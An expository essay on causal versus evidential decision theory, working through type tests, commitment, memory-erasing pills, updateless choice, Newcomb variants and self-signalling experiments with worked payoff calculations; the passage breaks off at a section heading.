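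Under CDT, a test of one's type is worth paying for when the best act depends on the result. The test in the smoking problem is useless to CDT agents because smoking is the better act for both types. The philosopher Andy Egan invented a case in which type does matter. Someone can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them and is fairly sure that she isn't one, but she is also fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose that her probability of being a psychopath is 5%, that a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to her and her own death −100, and that nine in ten people who press the button untested are psychopaths. Under CDT, the expected value of pressing is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so she presses. Under EDT, it is −89, so she doesn't press and gets 0. With an accurate test she could press only when it was safe,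 which is worth 9.5 if taking the test isn't itself a sign of psychopathy. She would therefore pay up to 5 for the test under CDT and up to 9.5 under EDT.

### Avoiding the test or committing beforehand

In an online discussion of the smoking problem, one participant suggested a genetic test to get around people's poor insight into their own motives. Another replied that the test wouldn't change anything, because an agent that gives up smoking for the sake of the good news would either avoid the test or commit beforehand to abstain whatever the result. It would do so for the same reason that it wouldn't want to see into Newcomb's opaque box.

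The first half of this reply matches the sums above when $x$ is 0.5. The second half needs an assumption about what the commitment is evidence of. One participant remarked that the more someone wants to smoke, the less likely she is to be persuaded by an argument for abstaining. If so, making the commitment may be as good a sign as abstaining. Committing and then taking the test would score $-20-c$, so a free test does no harm and a paid one wastes money. By committing, the agent has given up the test's only advantage, which was the chance to smoke without the act being bad news.

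The commitment would also have to be binding, because the agent will want to smoke after either result. The reply leaves out a third possibility. If buying the test is a good enough sign, the agent should buy it and smoke.

The participants ended up agreeing that EDT attaches no importance to when something happened, only to whether the agent already knows about it. One of them had thought that an agent following EDT would commit itself only for problems that hadn't already started, which would seem to exclude smoking, since people have their genes from birth. They discussed *Parfit's hitchhiker*, a man stranded in the desert who gets a lift only if the driver expects him to pay on arrival. If he follows EDT and can bind himself, he does so in the desert. If he hasn't bound himself, he won't pay in town, because he already knows that he got the lift. So an agent can leave its commitment about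 smoking until just before it opens the envelope, however old its genes are.

### When only one type would pay

So far the agent has simply been given $x$. Now suppose that being the bad type means following CDT, as the first section suggested, so that $x$ depends on what the two types of agent do. Both types still slip one time in five when deciding whether to smoke, but suppose for now that neither slips when deciding whether to pay.

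CDT agents never pay, so an agent that pays must follow EDT and have the good type. Buying is then worth $10-c$, and the agent learns nothing new from the result. The first EDT agent to notice this would pay up to 30, because abstaining without taking the test still scores −20.

That score changes as others follow. Of 1,000 agents, 100 followers of CDT abstain by mistake, and 400 followers of EDT abstain if none of them buys. If a share $b$ of the followers of EDT buy the test, the number of untested abstainers among them falls to $400(1-b)$. The probability of the bad type given abstaining untested is then

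$$\frac{100}{100+400(1-b)}=\frac{1}{5-4b}.$$

| Share of EDT agents who buy | Probability of bad type, untested abstainer | Highest price an EDT agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 30 |
| Half | 0.33 | 43 |
| Three-quarters | 0.50 | 60 |
| Nine in ten | 0.71 | 81 |
| All | 1 | 100 |

(In the last row, an agent that doesn't buy is certain to be ill, so it may as well smoke. It therefore compares $10-c$ with −90.)

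The price rises because buying can be good news about an agent's type only if not buying is bad news. The overall probability of the bad type, 0.5, is a weighted average of the probabilities for buyers and non-buyers. While buyers are rare, the probability for non-buyers stays close to 0.5. Once every follower of EDT buys, an agent without a receipt knows that it follows CDT.

These beliefs are consistent with what the agents do if all followers of EDT buy, at any price below 100. But the opposite belief can be consistent too. Suppose that nobody buys on purpose, but the same small fraction of each type buys by accident. Half the buyers then have the bad type, so under EDT even a free test isn't worth taking, and still nobody buys on purpose. Treutlein's smokers faced the same difficulty, since smoking was a sign of their type only if enough of them already smoked.

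Refusal is easy to upset when the test is cheap. At a price of 10, $x$ has to be below 0.2, so buying becomes worthwhile under EDT once its followers buy more than four times as often as those of CDT. If accidental buyers are one in a thousand, a few curious followers of EDT could lead the rest to buy at this price, whereas at a price of 60, three-quarters of EDT's followers would have to be buying already.

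An agent who follows EDT would rather pay a penny for the test than take it for free, because followers of CDT don't mind taking a free test. If half of them take it, along with everyone who follows EDT, a third of the people tested have the bad type and the test scores about −23. Charging a penny would deter the followers of CDT and raise the score to almost 10.

This requires agents that don't know which theory they follow, since an agent that knew it followed EDT would smoke without buying anything. The agents must also fail to work this out while deciding whether to buy. That is a demanding assumption, because they have to understand that followers of CDT wouldn't pay. An agent about to pay could notice what its decision reveals, decide not to pay after all, and smoke. If followers of EDT generally did this, hardly anyone would pay, and paying would no longer be evidence of the good type.

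### Symptomatic acts under CDT

Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, calls an act *symptomatic* if it is evidence for a state that it has no tendency to cause. Smoking and buying the test are both symptomatic acts. Maher showed that such acts can also cause problems for CDT when the evidence they provide might influence a later choice. CDT may then recommend against using CDT for that choice. If the agent knows it will use CDT anyway, CDT may recommend against making a free observation, and may even favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

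*The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz 2023) simplifies one of Maher's examples. A psychologist named Finkelstein puts one quarter in a black box and another in a white box. A player may bet that the coin in the black box is heads up, winning 50 cents if she is right and losing $1 if she is wrong. Before she decides whether to bet, she may look in the white box. Finkelstein has already predicted whether she will look, and if he predicted she would, he left the coin in the black box heads up.

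Suppose that the probability of heads is 0.5 before she decides anything and 0.9 once she has looked, and that the white box's coin tells her nothing about the other one. She should bet only if the probability of heads is above two-thirds. If she looks, she will bet, because she will then expect to win 35 cents on average. But under CDT she evaluates that future bet now, with the probability at 0.5, and expects to lose 25 cents. She would pay up to 25 cents not to look at a coin that has nothing to tell her. (These figures are simpler than Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's own for the 90% case, which don't average out correctly.)

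If she could make sure she wouldn't bet, whatever she saw, looking would do her no harm. This fits Maher's other finding, that CDT never recommends against free observation if the agent can control its future choices. Committing, before she looks, not to bet is the causalist's counterpart of committing to abstain before taking a gene test.

A perfectly accurate test of one's type can't mislead a follower of CDT in this way. Finkelstein's player does badly, judged by her earlier beliefs, because looking shifts her beliefs and the coin she sees doesn't correct them. A perfect test reveals the agent's type whatever the purchase suggested, and an agent that knows its type chooses at least as well as one that doesn't. With a less accurate test, the purchase would still partly influence the agent's beliefs about its type and could affect its later choice.

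Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proposes to solve the problem by adding Jeffrey's ratifiability condition to CDT. The player must evaluate looking on the supposition that she has decided to look. She then uses the same probabilities for her present decision and her expected later one, so Good's reasoning applies again. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proves that, under certain assumptions, looking for free always meets this condition. The proof doesn't extend to type tests that cost something. If every follower of EDT buys the test, an agent that supposes it has bought one infers that it has the good type. It would then save the price $c$ by smoking without buying, so buying fails the condition at any positive price.

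He also argues that refusing free evidence can fail the test, but his example has a mistake in it. He makes looking and not looking equally likely, and puts the probability of heads at 0.5 overall and 0.6 given looking. He then assumes that not looking is no evidence at all. But if looking is a sign of heads, not looking must be a sign of tails, just as not buying became a bad sign when buying was a good one. The probability given not looking has to be 0.4. With 0.5, a player who had decided not to look would gain about 4 cents on average by looking after all. With 0.4, she would lose nearly 2 cents, so not looking passes as well. (His proof about looking survives the correction, and a more informative coin in the white box would restore his other conclusion.)

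### News without benefit

A causalist will object that the buyer at the clinic gets nothing for its money. If all followers of EDT buy for 60, each ends up with −50, although they were healthy all along and could have ended up with 10 by smoking without buying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the causalist's principle that a good decision aims at a good outcome and not merely at evidence of one.

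The objection is stronger if the law requires everyone to take the test for free. Being tested is then no sign of type, and an agent following EDT values the test at −40 and wishes to avoid it. Yet this agent would have bought the test for 60 if only followers of EDT were buying it, and the result would have been the same.

Evidentialists can reply that buyers fare better, with −50 against an untested smoker's −90, and that an agent deciding what to do has reason to care which group it will be in. But this comparison isn't fair if people get the illness because they follow CDT. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which anyone who has endorsed CDT may order from a five-star menu, while those who have endorsed EDT must choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causalists eat better, but this is no evidence for their theory.

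Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, makes the point with eye colour. An observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes, and blue-eyed people tend to take one box. They get rich only because the observer favours them. Even a follower of EDT takes both boxes if she knows her eye colour. If she didn't know it, looking in a mirror would be a type test, and she could have the same reason to refuse it as to refuse the test for the gene.

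Wells therefore looked for a case in which everyone has the same chances. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The player can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor forecasts which she will do and then sets a light:

| | Forecast: takes it free | Forecast: pays |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the box | on | on or off, by coin toss |
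| Invoice in the box | on or off, by coin toss | off |

The player can look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it. Suppose that she follows EDT and thinks the predictor is never wrong. If she sees the light on, paying for the box is conclusive evidence of the check and scores $3,000, against about $2,667 for taking it free. If she sees it off, taking it free is conclusive evidence of the invoice and scores −$4,000, against about −$3,667 for paying. So she would waste $3,000 either way. She foresees this, pays $2,000 not to look, and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. (Wells lets them play every month but erases their memories between rounds.)

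An evidentialist who could bind herself to look and then take the box for free would do as well as the causalist. Wells replies that the causalist can't bind herself either, so this inability can't be what makes the evidentialist poorer. That seems right as an explanation of the difference. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that EDT is flawed but object to the example. They argue that because the two players expect to choose differently, they don't face the same decision problem.

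Isaacs and Levinstein also describe a purchase that EDT would not recommend. A company warns its customers the day before they get a migraine, and for an extra fee it will send false warnings too, so that each warning is less alarming. EDT gives the customer no reason to pay the fee, since paying isn't evidence of fewer migraines. But once she has received a warning, she would be glad to learn that she had paid. An evidentialist can therefore deny that she pays for good news whenever she can, because she pays only if the payment itself is evidence about something she cares about.

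Letting half the followers of each theory carry the gene would make the type test fair in the way Wells wanted. A follower of EDT who pays 20 to avoid the result and then abstains averages −70, while a follower of CDT who smokes averages −40. But the 0.2 is again wrong for followers of EDT, because they all abstain and half of them carry the gene. If they knew that, they would smoke without being tested and have no reason to pay to avoid the result.

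## Whether an agent can commit to forgetting its choice

An agent that would refuse a free test of its type may also want to forget an earlier choice, because the memory can reveal its type just as the test would. But forgetting a choice can't make it a better choice. As with Demski's smoke-lovers, an act's value under EDT depends on the news it carries when the agent chooses it, and a pill that erased the memory an hour later wouldn't change that news.

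Forgetting can matter only through what comes afterwards. The memory might change a later choice, or it might simply make the agent miserable.

### A pill before breakfast

This example is invented, since no published case seems to place forgetting between two choices of this kind. Before ordering tea or coffee at breakfast, an agent may take a pill that will erase its memory of the order by noon. Only the bad type orders one of the drinks and only the good type orders the other. The agent doesn't learn which drink goes with which type until noon, so it can't choose one to get good news about its type. In the afternoon it decides whether to smoke, with the same payoffs as before.

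An agent that skips the pill knows its type by the afternoon and smokes. An agent that takes the pill still assigns equal probability to each type, so under EDT it abstains. The pill doesn't change the agent's type, so taking it leaves the agent 10 worse off whichever type it is, with −100 instead of −90 or 0 instead of 10.

Before breakfast, EDT nevertheless favours the pill. Taking it and then abstaining scores −20, while skipping it and then smoking scores −40, the average of −90 and 10. The agent would pay up to 20 for the pill, just as it would have paid up to 20 to keep the clinic from telling it a test result. By noon it would no longer want the pill, because it would know its type and prefer to smoke. A resolution to take the pill at noon would therefore fail, and the agent has to swallow it before breakfast or not at all. (Under CDT the agent smokes with or without the memory, so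 it has no use for the pill.)

In a Newcomb version of this example, two boxes replace the cigarette, and the breakfast order shows whether the opaque box is full. The effect of the pill depends on what the predictor looked at. If it looked at a fixed trait, such as a gene, forgetting can't change what is in the box, and an agent that has forgotten its breakfast order gives up $1,000 by leaving the other box. The predictor might instead have forecast the afternoon's choice itself, taking the pill into account, with 99% accuracy. In that case, an agent that remembers its order knows what the opaque box holds and takes both boxes, so the predictor has almost certainly left the opaque box empty. An agent that has forgotten its order follows EDT and takes only the opaque box, which the predictor has almost certainly filled.

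| Afternoon decision of an agent following EDT | Remembers breakfast | Forgets breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking, bad type | −90 | −100 |
| Smoking, good type | 10 | 0 |
| Predictor read a fixed trait, box full | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Predictor read a fixed trait, box empty | $1,000 | $0 |
| Predictor forecast the choice (average) | $11,000 | $990,000 |

Only the last row gives the agent a reason to forget other than managing the news. In that case, remembering breakfast is as harmful as looking into the box. A follower of CDT doesn't benefit from the pill even then, because it takes both boxes even without knowing what they hold.

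### What a gap in the memory means

Suppose the agent had no pill before breakfast but could still erase the memory at noon, after finding out what its order meant. It would have no financial reason to do so, because it could take $1,001,000 if the box was full and still get $1,000 if it was empty. An agent would want *selective forgetting*, which means deciding after the choice whether to forget it, only if it minded the belief itself.

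*Selective Memory of a Psychological Agent* (Hagenbach and Koessler, 2021) models a person as two players with the same preferences. The earlier self learns a fact and decides whether to leave a note of it. The later self reads the note, if there is one, and acts. Leaving a note takes no effort, and notes can't be false. The person's utility may depend on what she believes as well as on what is true, so she might prefer to leave no note.

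However, the later self can draw conclusions from a missing note. Suppose people's characters come in ten equally common grades, and everyone likes to believe her grade is high. If people leave a note of their grade only when it is 6 or above, someone who finds no note infers a grade between 1 and 5, which averages 3. Those with a 4 or a 5 would rather have had a note, so they start leaving one. A missing note now means an average of 2, which gives those with a 3 a reason to leave one, and so on. In the end only people with a 1 leave no note, so a missing note is as informative as one that reads "1".

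In general, this outcome is stable if there is some worst case $\hat\theta$ that nobody wants to be mistaken for. Write $u(a,\theta,\theta')$ for the utility of doing $a$ when the truth is $\theta$ and the belief is $\theta'$, and $a^*(\theta)$ for the best act of someone who is sure of $\theta$. The condition is

$$u\big(a^*(\theta),\theta,\theta\big)\;\ge\;u\big(a^*(\hat\theta),\theta,\hat\theta\big)\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

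If the later self takes a missing note to mean $\hat\theta$, the earlier self does at least as well by recording the truth, whatever it is. Hagenbach and Koessler prove that there is such a worst case for several broad kinds of preference. One is that of a person who adds the pleasure of a flattering belief to her material payoff, and another is that of a person who enjoys or dreads the future in advance. (They don't prove that full memory is always the only stable outcome. They also give an exception, a person who dislikes believing the truth whatever it is. However she reads a missing note, there is some truth that she would rather not have recorded.)

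Perfect memory matters a great deal here. If people sometimes fail to leave a note through no fault of their own, the later self can't be sure that a missing note is bad news, and the earlier self can hide behind the accidents. Suppose that character is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the person's utility depends only on her acts and beliefs, and that she is able to leave a note with probability $\alpha$. By the model's equations, she leaves one only if her number is above

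$$\theta_D=\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}{1+\sqrt{1-\alpha}}.$$

If a quarter of her notes are lost by accident, she suppresses everything below one-third. If only 1% are lost, she still suppresses everything below 0.09, so a small rate of accidental loss can hide a larger amount of deliberate forgetting.

Forgetting can also lead to bad decisions, which limits how much an agent would choose to forget. In one of the paper's examples, a person decides whether to do a good deed. The deed costs her $c$ and benefits her in proportion to her moral motivation, and she also enjoys thinking well of herself. If $c$ and the weight on self-image are both one-third, and notes are lost half the time, she suppresses levels of motivation between about 0.26 and 0.48 and records the rest, including the lowest. Someone with motivation near zero who found no note would think herself fairly moral and do the good deed,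 and she would lose more by doing it than she gained from the flattering belief.

The same inference applies to an agent with a bad type. Suppose that at noon every agent with the bad type erases its memory of breakfast, and no other agent does. An agent with a gap in its memory can then be certain that it has the bad type, so it has gained nothing. Now suppose that a fifth of all agents would have lost the memory anyway. Among 1,000 agents split evenly between the types, all 500 of the bad type and 100 of the good type have the gap. An agent with the gap then has an 83% probability of having the bad type, so erasing the memory offers some comfort. It offers much more to a naive agent, which Hagenbach and Koessler also consider, because such an agent draws no conclusion from the gap and goes back to even odds. But an agent that knows its own habits well enough to learn its type from a drink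 order would probably not be that naive.

### Who would take the pill

The earlier self in that model knows the fact before she decides whether to record it. *Blanket forgetting* avoids this difficulty because the agent commits, before it chooses, to forget its choice whatever it is. If agents of both types are equally likely to take the pill before breakfast, the resulting gap in memory is not evidence about the agent's type.

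The two types might not be equally likely to take the pill, perhaps because the bad type is more anxious. Suppose that only a few agents take it, so an agent that skips it still has an even chance of being the bad type. If a share $y$ of those who take the pill are the bad type, an agent that takes it and later abstains has probability $y/(4-3y)$ of being the bad type. When $y$ is 0.5, this gives the familiar 0.2 and a score of −20. When $y$ is 0.7, the score is about −37, and when $y$ is above 8/11, or about 73%, the score falls below the −40 that an agent gets by skipping the pill. So EDT can favour the pill even if taking it is a fairly bad sign, because abstaining in the afternoon is a good sign that makes up for it.

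The plan can also fail if remembering the pill tells the agent that it has the good type. Suppose the bad type consists in following CDT, as before, and the pill costs a penny. Followers of CDT won't pay for something that makes no difference to them, so only followers of EDT take it. In the afternoon an agent can't remember its breakfast but does remember paying a penny to forget. It concludes that it follows EDT and has the good type, and it smokes. To prevent this, the pill would have to erase the memory of buying it too, or someone would have to give it to everybody.

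The comments on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* discuss the same difficulty for robots that change their decision theory rather than their memory. The robots that love smoking hardly ever smoke, so one commenter suggested that the robots could hand control to successors that follow CDT and can consult the robots' true utility function. If both kinds of robot did this, handing over control would not be evidence of what a robot wanted. The smoke-lovers' successors would then smoke and the others' would not, which is what each robot would want if it knew its own desires.

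Another commenter objected that robots that don't love smoking would lose by handing over control. Such a robot doesn't know its own type, so it must allow that its successor might check the utility function, find that it loves smoking, and smoke. The exchange gives no figures, but we can calculate them from Demski's payoffs. With equal numbers of each kind, a smoke-lover values handing over at 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 0 = −45, against −50 for keeping control and abstaining. A robot that doesn't love smoking values it at 0.5 × (−101) + 0.5 × 0 = −50.5, against the same −50. So smoke-lovers want to hand over, while the others slightly prefer not to. Handing over then indicates a love of smoking, and once smoke-lovers make up more than about 56% of the few robots that do it, even they no longer want to.

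A robot that doesn't love smoking could write its dislike into the successor by hand, but it would then learn its own preference from what it had written. A smoke-lover that wrote down its love of smoking would likewise learn that the hunter was coming. The second commenter had also considered a policy that switched between consulting the true utility function and using a handwritten one, but thought any useful version would reveal too much about the robot's motives. The first commenter agreed, and added that things get strange if an agent doesn't commit to a policy once and for all, because it doesn't trust its future self.

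A pill for forgetting would have the same problem whenever one type had more to gain from it. Even a small difference can be enough. In the robots' case, the arrangement fails if one side loses half a point.

### Working out the choice again

Even if everyone takes the pill, the agent may be able to work out what it chose. It can ask itself at noon whether it feels like tea or coffee. If its tastes haven't changed since the morning, it can infer from the answer what it ordered, and so what type it is.

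An agent can also reconstruct a forgotten choice that came from calculation. If it knows that it follows EDT and knows the figures in the smoking problem, it can redo the calculation and conclude that it must have abstained. The only thing it can't recover this way is a slip, such as smoking by accident after deciding to abstain. If the type is the decision theory, the agent doesn't even need to reconstruct the old choice. It can tell that it follows EDT by noticing that it now evaluates acts by the evidence they provide.

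So the pill would have to remove the record of the choice and also either whatever produced the choice or the agent's access to it. Removing a taste or a decision rule could change what the agent does in the afternoon, which might defeat the purpose. Blocking access would put the agent in the same position as Demski's robots. A robot's epistemic module can't redo a decision because it has no access to the utility function behind it, so erasing the record of what the robot did would leave it without that information. But an agent that can forget its choices this thoroughly could hardly understand them even before forgetting them.

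(A craving is awkward in another way. The pill might remove today's craving along with today's cigarette, but if the gene is still there, the craving will probably be back tomorrow.)

### Ignoring a memory instead of losing it

In the Newcomb version, the pill makes the agent act in the afternoon as it would have wanted to before breakfast. Perhaps the agent could do this with its memory intact. That would be an updateless choice, which for Demski means following a policy that the agent's decision theory picked as soon as the agent was born.

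An updateless follower of EDT doesn't need the pill to get the million. Before breakfast, the best policy is to take only the opaque box whatever the order shows. At noon the agent remembers its order, knows what the box holds, and still takes one box. Because the predictor foresees this, the policy is worth $990,000. The agent gives up $1,000 that it knows it could have, and one time in a hundred it takes only a box that it knows is empty. Many people find this irrational, but the pill leads to exactly the same outcomes and differs only in that the agent doesn't know what it is giving up.

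A puzzle called *XOR blackmail* shows the appeal of such policies. A homeowner may have termites, which would cost her $1 million. A reliable predictor who knows whether she has them sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: she has termites, or she would pay on receiving the letter. When the letter arrives, EDT tells her to pay, because people who pay don't have termites. But paying can't get rid of termites. If 1% of houses have them, someone whose policy is to pay loses $10,000 on average to termites and another $990 to the letter-writer, while someone whose policy is to refuse loses only the $10,000. As *Smoking Lesion Steelman* notes, updateless EDT gets this right. (A homeowner who forgot every letter as soon as she had read it would do equally well.)

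Updateless choice does worse in the smoking version. Before breakfast, EDT prefers a policy of abstaining whatever the order shows, again because abstaining is good news. So an updateless follower of EDT learns its type at noon and still abstains, although smoking is now 10 better and would tell it nothing new. It makes the same mistake as the agent that took the pill, even though it knows all the facts. How well updateless choice works therefore depends on the theory used to pick the policy and the standpoint from which the policy is picked.

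Demski's robots had no helpful standpoint of that kind, and a pill wouldn't help them either, because a robot facing its only decision has no record of past choices to erase. The right standpoint is obvious for the breakfast agent but not for someone with a gene or a lifelong way of reasoning, who may never have understood the problem while having no evidence about herself. She would have to imagine a version of herself that never existed and decide how much that version knew. If it knew too little, she would have no reason to trust its judgment.

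### Whether the later self will go along

An agent that isn't updateless can't count on carrying out a plan just because it was a good one. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz argues that an agent should treat its future acts like the acts of someone else. The paper discusses two chapters of Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, where Ahmed presents a puzzle called *Newcomb Insurance*.

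In this puzzle the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if a predictor, who is almost never wrong, expected the player to take only the opaque box. After choosing, but before seeing her winnings, the player must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
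|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet on "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet on "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

A player who follows CDT will bet on "right" after choosing her boxes. She knows this while she is choosing, so if she also expects the predictor to have forecast one box, she takes one box and expects $125. But she would have been $50 better off, whatever the predictor forecast, if she had taken both boxes and bet on "wrong". Likewise, if she takes both boxes and bets on "right", she would have been $50 better off either way with one box and a bet on "wrong". Ahmed uses this as an objection to CDT. Causalists take both boxes in Newcomb's problem because that is sure to leave them better off, yet here they make one pair of choices when another was sure to leave them better off.

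Schwarz replies that the player can never choose a pair, because she controls only the choice of box when she chooses a box and only the bet when she bets. Her earlier and later selves are in a similar position to two prisoners who betray each other. Both prisoners would have been better off if both had kept quiet, but that doesn't give either a reason to keep quiet, because neither controls what the other does.

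Being able to bind herself wouldn't necessarily help her. Suppose that she can also toss a coin to choose between one box and both, and that the predictor can't foresee how it will land. If she had to settle on a complete plan, CDT would have her toss the coin and bet on "wrong", for an average of $75. If she decides one step at a time, the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers recommends one box and then a bet on "right", for about $125. (This version picks the best of the ratifiable options.)

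The pill can be thought of as letting the agent decide before breakfast what it will know when it chooses in the afternoon, but not what it will choose. Schwarz would expect a person's plans and later choices to agree only if her basic desires stay the same and she changes her beliefs by conditionalizing, and even then not always. An agent that takes the pill forgets some of what it has learned, so it can't conditionalize on it and has even less reason to expect its plans and choices to agree.

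Followers of EDT face a further question, which is whether a choice they expect to make later is already evidence now. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, found two natural ways to extend EDT to a series of choices. Let $h$ be what has happened so far, $a$ the next act, $e$ what the agent observes after it, $u(e)$ the utility of that observation and $\pi$ the agent's policy for all later acts. The value of the next act is

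$$\text{Action form:}\quad V(ha)=\sum_e P(e\mid h,a)\,\big[u(e)+V(hae)\big]$$

$$\text{Policy form:}\quad V(ha)=\sum_e P(e\mid h,a,\pi)\,\big[u(e)+V(hae)\big]$$

Under the action form, the agent treats only its next act as evidence about what it will observe next. Under the policy form, it also treats everything it would do afterwards as evidence. The paper describes this as the difference between "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am". CDT has only one extension because it doesn't treat the agent's present or future choices as evidence about hidden facts.

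In one of the paper's examples, a Newcomb player may look into the opaque box before choosing. This example has the same structure as the breakfast case, with looking in place of remembering. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the decision to look is not itself evidence of what the box contains.

| Plan | Action form | Policy form |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
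| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 |

Under the policy form, looking and then taking one box scores as high as any other plan. But the agent can't carry out this plan, because it would take both boxes once it had looked. Everitt and colleagues therefore allow only plans that the agent would still want to follow at every step, and under both forms this leaves taking one box without looking. This rules out looking and then taking one box, which an updateless agent could do.

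Under the policy form, an agent that can't stick to one box after looking would pay up to $979,000 not to look, compared with $489,000 under the action form. At the moment of looking, an agent using the policy form already counts its later decision to take both boxes as a sign that the box is empty, while an agent using the action form doesn't yet do so. In that sense the agent using the policy form has the news before it acts, and to be rid of the news it would have to forget its plan as well as the act.

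A contract can bind an agent without affecting its memory. In another of the paper's examples, a Newcomb player can pay $300,000 to sign an agreement that will cost her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. Taking the second box would then lose her $1,000, so she takes only one. A follower of CDT signs if she can do so before the prediction, because signing is worth $700,000 and refusing only $501,000. A follower of EDT refuses, since she would take one box anyway and expects $990,000. But if she were going to remember something that told her what was in the box, she would do better to sign, under either form. On these figures, a pill that made her forget it would be worth up to $290,000 more to her than the contract. The follower of CDT needs the contract because she would still take both boxes after forgetting.

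In the paper's last example, the two forms lead to different acts. Half of all agents have a parasite that makes them fond of cats and leaves them worse off by 10. An agent can pay 4 to have a doctor test for the parasite and remove it. If it doesn't, it may meet a kitten, which it would enjoy petting, but agents with the parasite are more likely to pet kittens. Under both forms, an agent that met a kitten would leave it alone. Under the policy form, the agent treats this as evidence that it doesn't have the parasite, even before it has met a kitten. It scores skipping the doctor at −3.5, which is better than the −4 for going, so it doesn't go. Under the action form, it scores skipping the doctor at −4.3, so it goes.

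The score of −3.5 depends on an odd detail of the calculation. Of 1,000 agents that stay away from the doctor, 500 have the parasite, and 400 of these never meet a kitten. The model still has them perform a second act, which has no effect, and half of them happen to perform the one labelled "no". The policy form counts those 200 as agents that would leave a kitten alone and drops the other 200. If it kept all 400, staying away would score about −5.1 and the agent would see the doctor. If it kept only the 80 who would have left a kitten alone, at the paper's rate of one in five, the score would be −2. This last count seems closest to the idea behind the policy form, and it strengthens the paper's point that an agent can be so reassured by what it would do that it leaves a curable illness untreated.

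## How people read their character from their choices, and forget them

In a laboratory experiment, undergraduates behaved somewhat like an agent that skips the doctor because it would have left a kitten alone. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked 38 students to hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. Some heard that people with a long life expectancy tolerate cold water better after exercising, and others heard that such people tolerate it less well. After exercising, the students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had heard was associated with a long life.

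This is a smoking-type problem with pain in place of pleasure. Holding on longer doesn't improve anyone's heart, so students who did it were suffering for the sake of a good sign. Those in the other group got their good sign with less pain, by taking their arms out sooner. The hidden type was physical, and people might respond differently to news about which decision theory they follow.

A second experiment was closer to Newcomb's problem. Quattrone and Tversky gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters decide the margin in an election. Under the first theory, a student who voted could imagine that like-minded people would vote too, while under the second, her vote was no sign of who would win. A single vote had the same effect on the result under both theories, but students who read the first were more likely to say they would vote.

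### Self-signalling

These students may have been reasoning roughly as EDT recommends. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec offered a different explanation, which they called *self-signalling*. On their account, people get one kind of reward from an act's effects and another from what they learn about themselves by doing it. A dieter who goes to bed hungry may enjoy the hunger a little because it shows she is keeping to her diet.

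Let $\theta$ be a person's actual disposition, which affects how much she would enjoy each act but which she can't observe directly. Let $v(\theta')$ be how good it feels to be sure of having disposition $\theta'$, and let $\lambda$ be the weight she gives to such feelings. In a simple form, the value of an act $a$ is

$$V(a,\theta)=u(a,\theta)+\lambda\sum_{\theta'}P(\theta'\mid a)\,v(\theta').$$

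The first term is *outcome utility* and the second is *diagnostic utility*. *A Response to Prelec* gives the example of someone who has quit smoking and is considering just one cigarette. Smoking it has positive outcome utility but negative diagnostic utility. Like one of Demski's robots, she has a disposition that guides her actions, and she has to infer it from them.

EDT's score for smoking in the first section's worked example has the same form, a pleasure plus a sum weighted by the probability of each type given the act. But even a follower of CDT can have a reason to abstain here, because the sum represents a feeling that the act causes, whereas in the earlier example it represents an illness that the act doesn't cause.

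Telling students that they would forget the whole trial an hour later would separate the two explanations of the cold-water result. A student who followed EDT would not be swayed by this, like Demski's smoke-lovers, but a self-signaller would have much less reason to hold on, because the feeling would last only an hour. Nobody appears to have run that experiment.

How much diagnostic utility an act provides depends on whether the person allows for her own wish to look good. Bodner and Prelec considered both people who make this allowance and people who take their acts at face value. In an invented example, half of a group of ex-smokers are securely cured and half are close to relapse. A single cigarette does no harm, and is worth 10 to those close to relapse and −2 to the cured. Being certain of being cured is worth 15 more than being certain of not being cured.

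An ex-smoker who takes her choices at face value thinks that only people close to relapse smoke and only the cured abstain. Smoking would give her 10 in pleasure but lower her self-image by 15, so she abstains whether or not she is cured. All such ex-smokers become certain that they are cured, although half of them are not.

If she understands her motive, she treats abstaining as weaker evidence that she is cured. If everyone abstained, abstaining would leave her with even odds of being cured. That is worth only 7.5, so those close to relapse would rather smoke, which is worth 10 to them. The two options are worth the same to them when half of them smoke. Two-thirds of the people who abstain are then cured, so abstaining is worth 15 × 2/3 = 10.

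Suppose that everyone takes a pill that erases the evening before anyone has time to reflect on it. Those close to relapse all smoke, the cured don't, and the next morning everyone is back at even odds about which type they are. The average payoff rises from 10 to 12.5, because a quarter of the group no longer give up a cigarette worth 10 to protect their self-image. Forgetting therefore has a real benefit even without a predictor. But those close to relapse gain 7.5 from the pill and the cured lose 2.5, so if people could choose whether to take it, taking it would be a sign of being close to relapse.

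### Not noticing the effort

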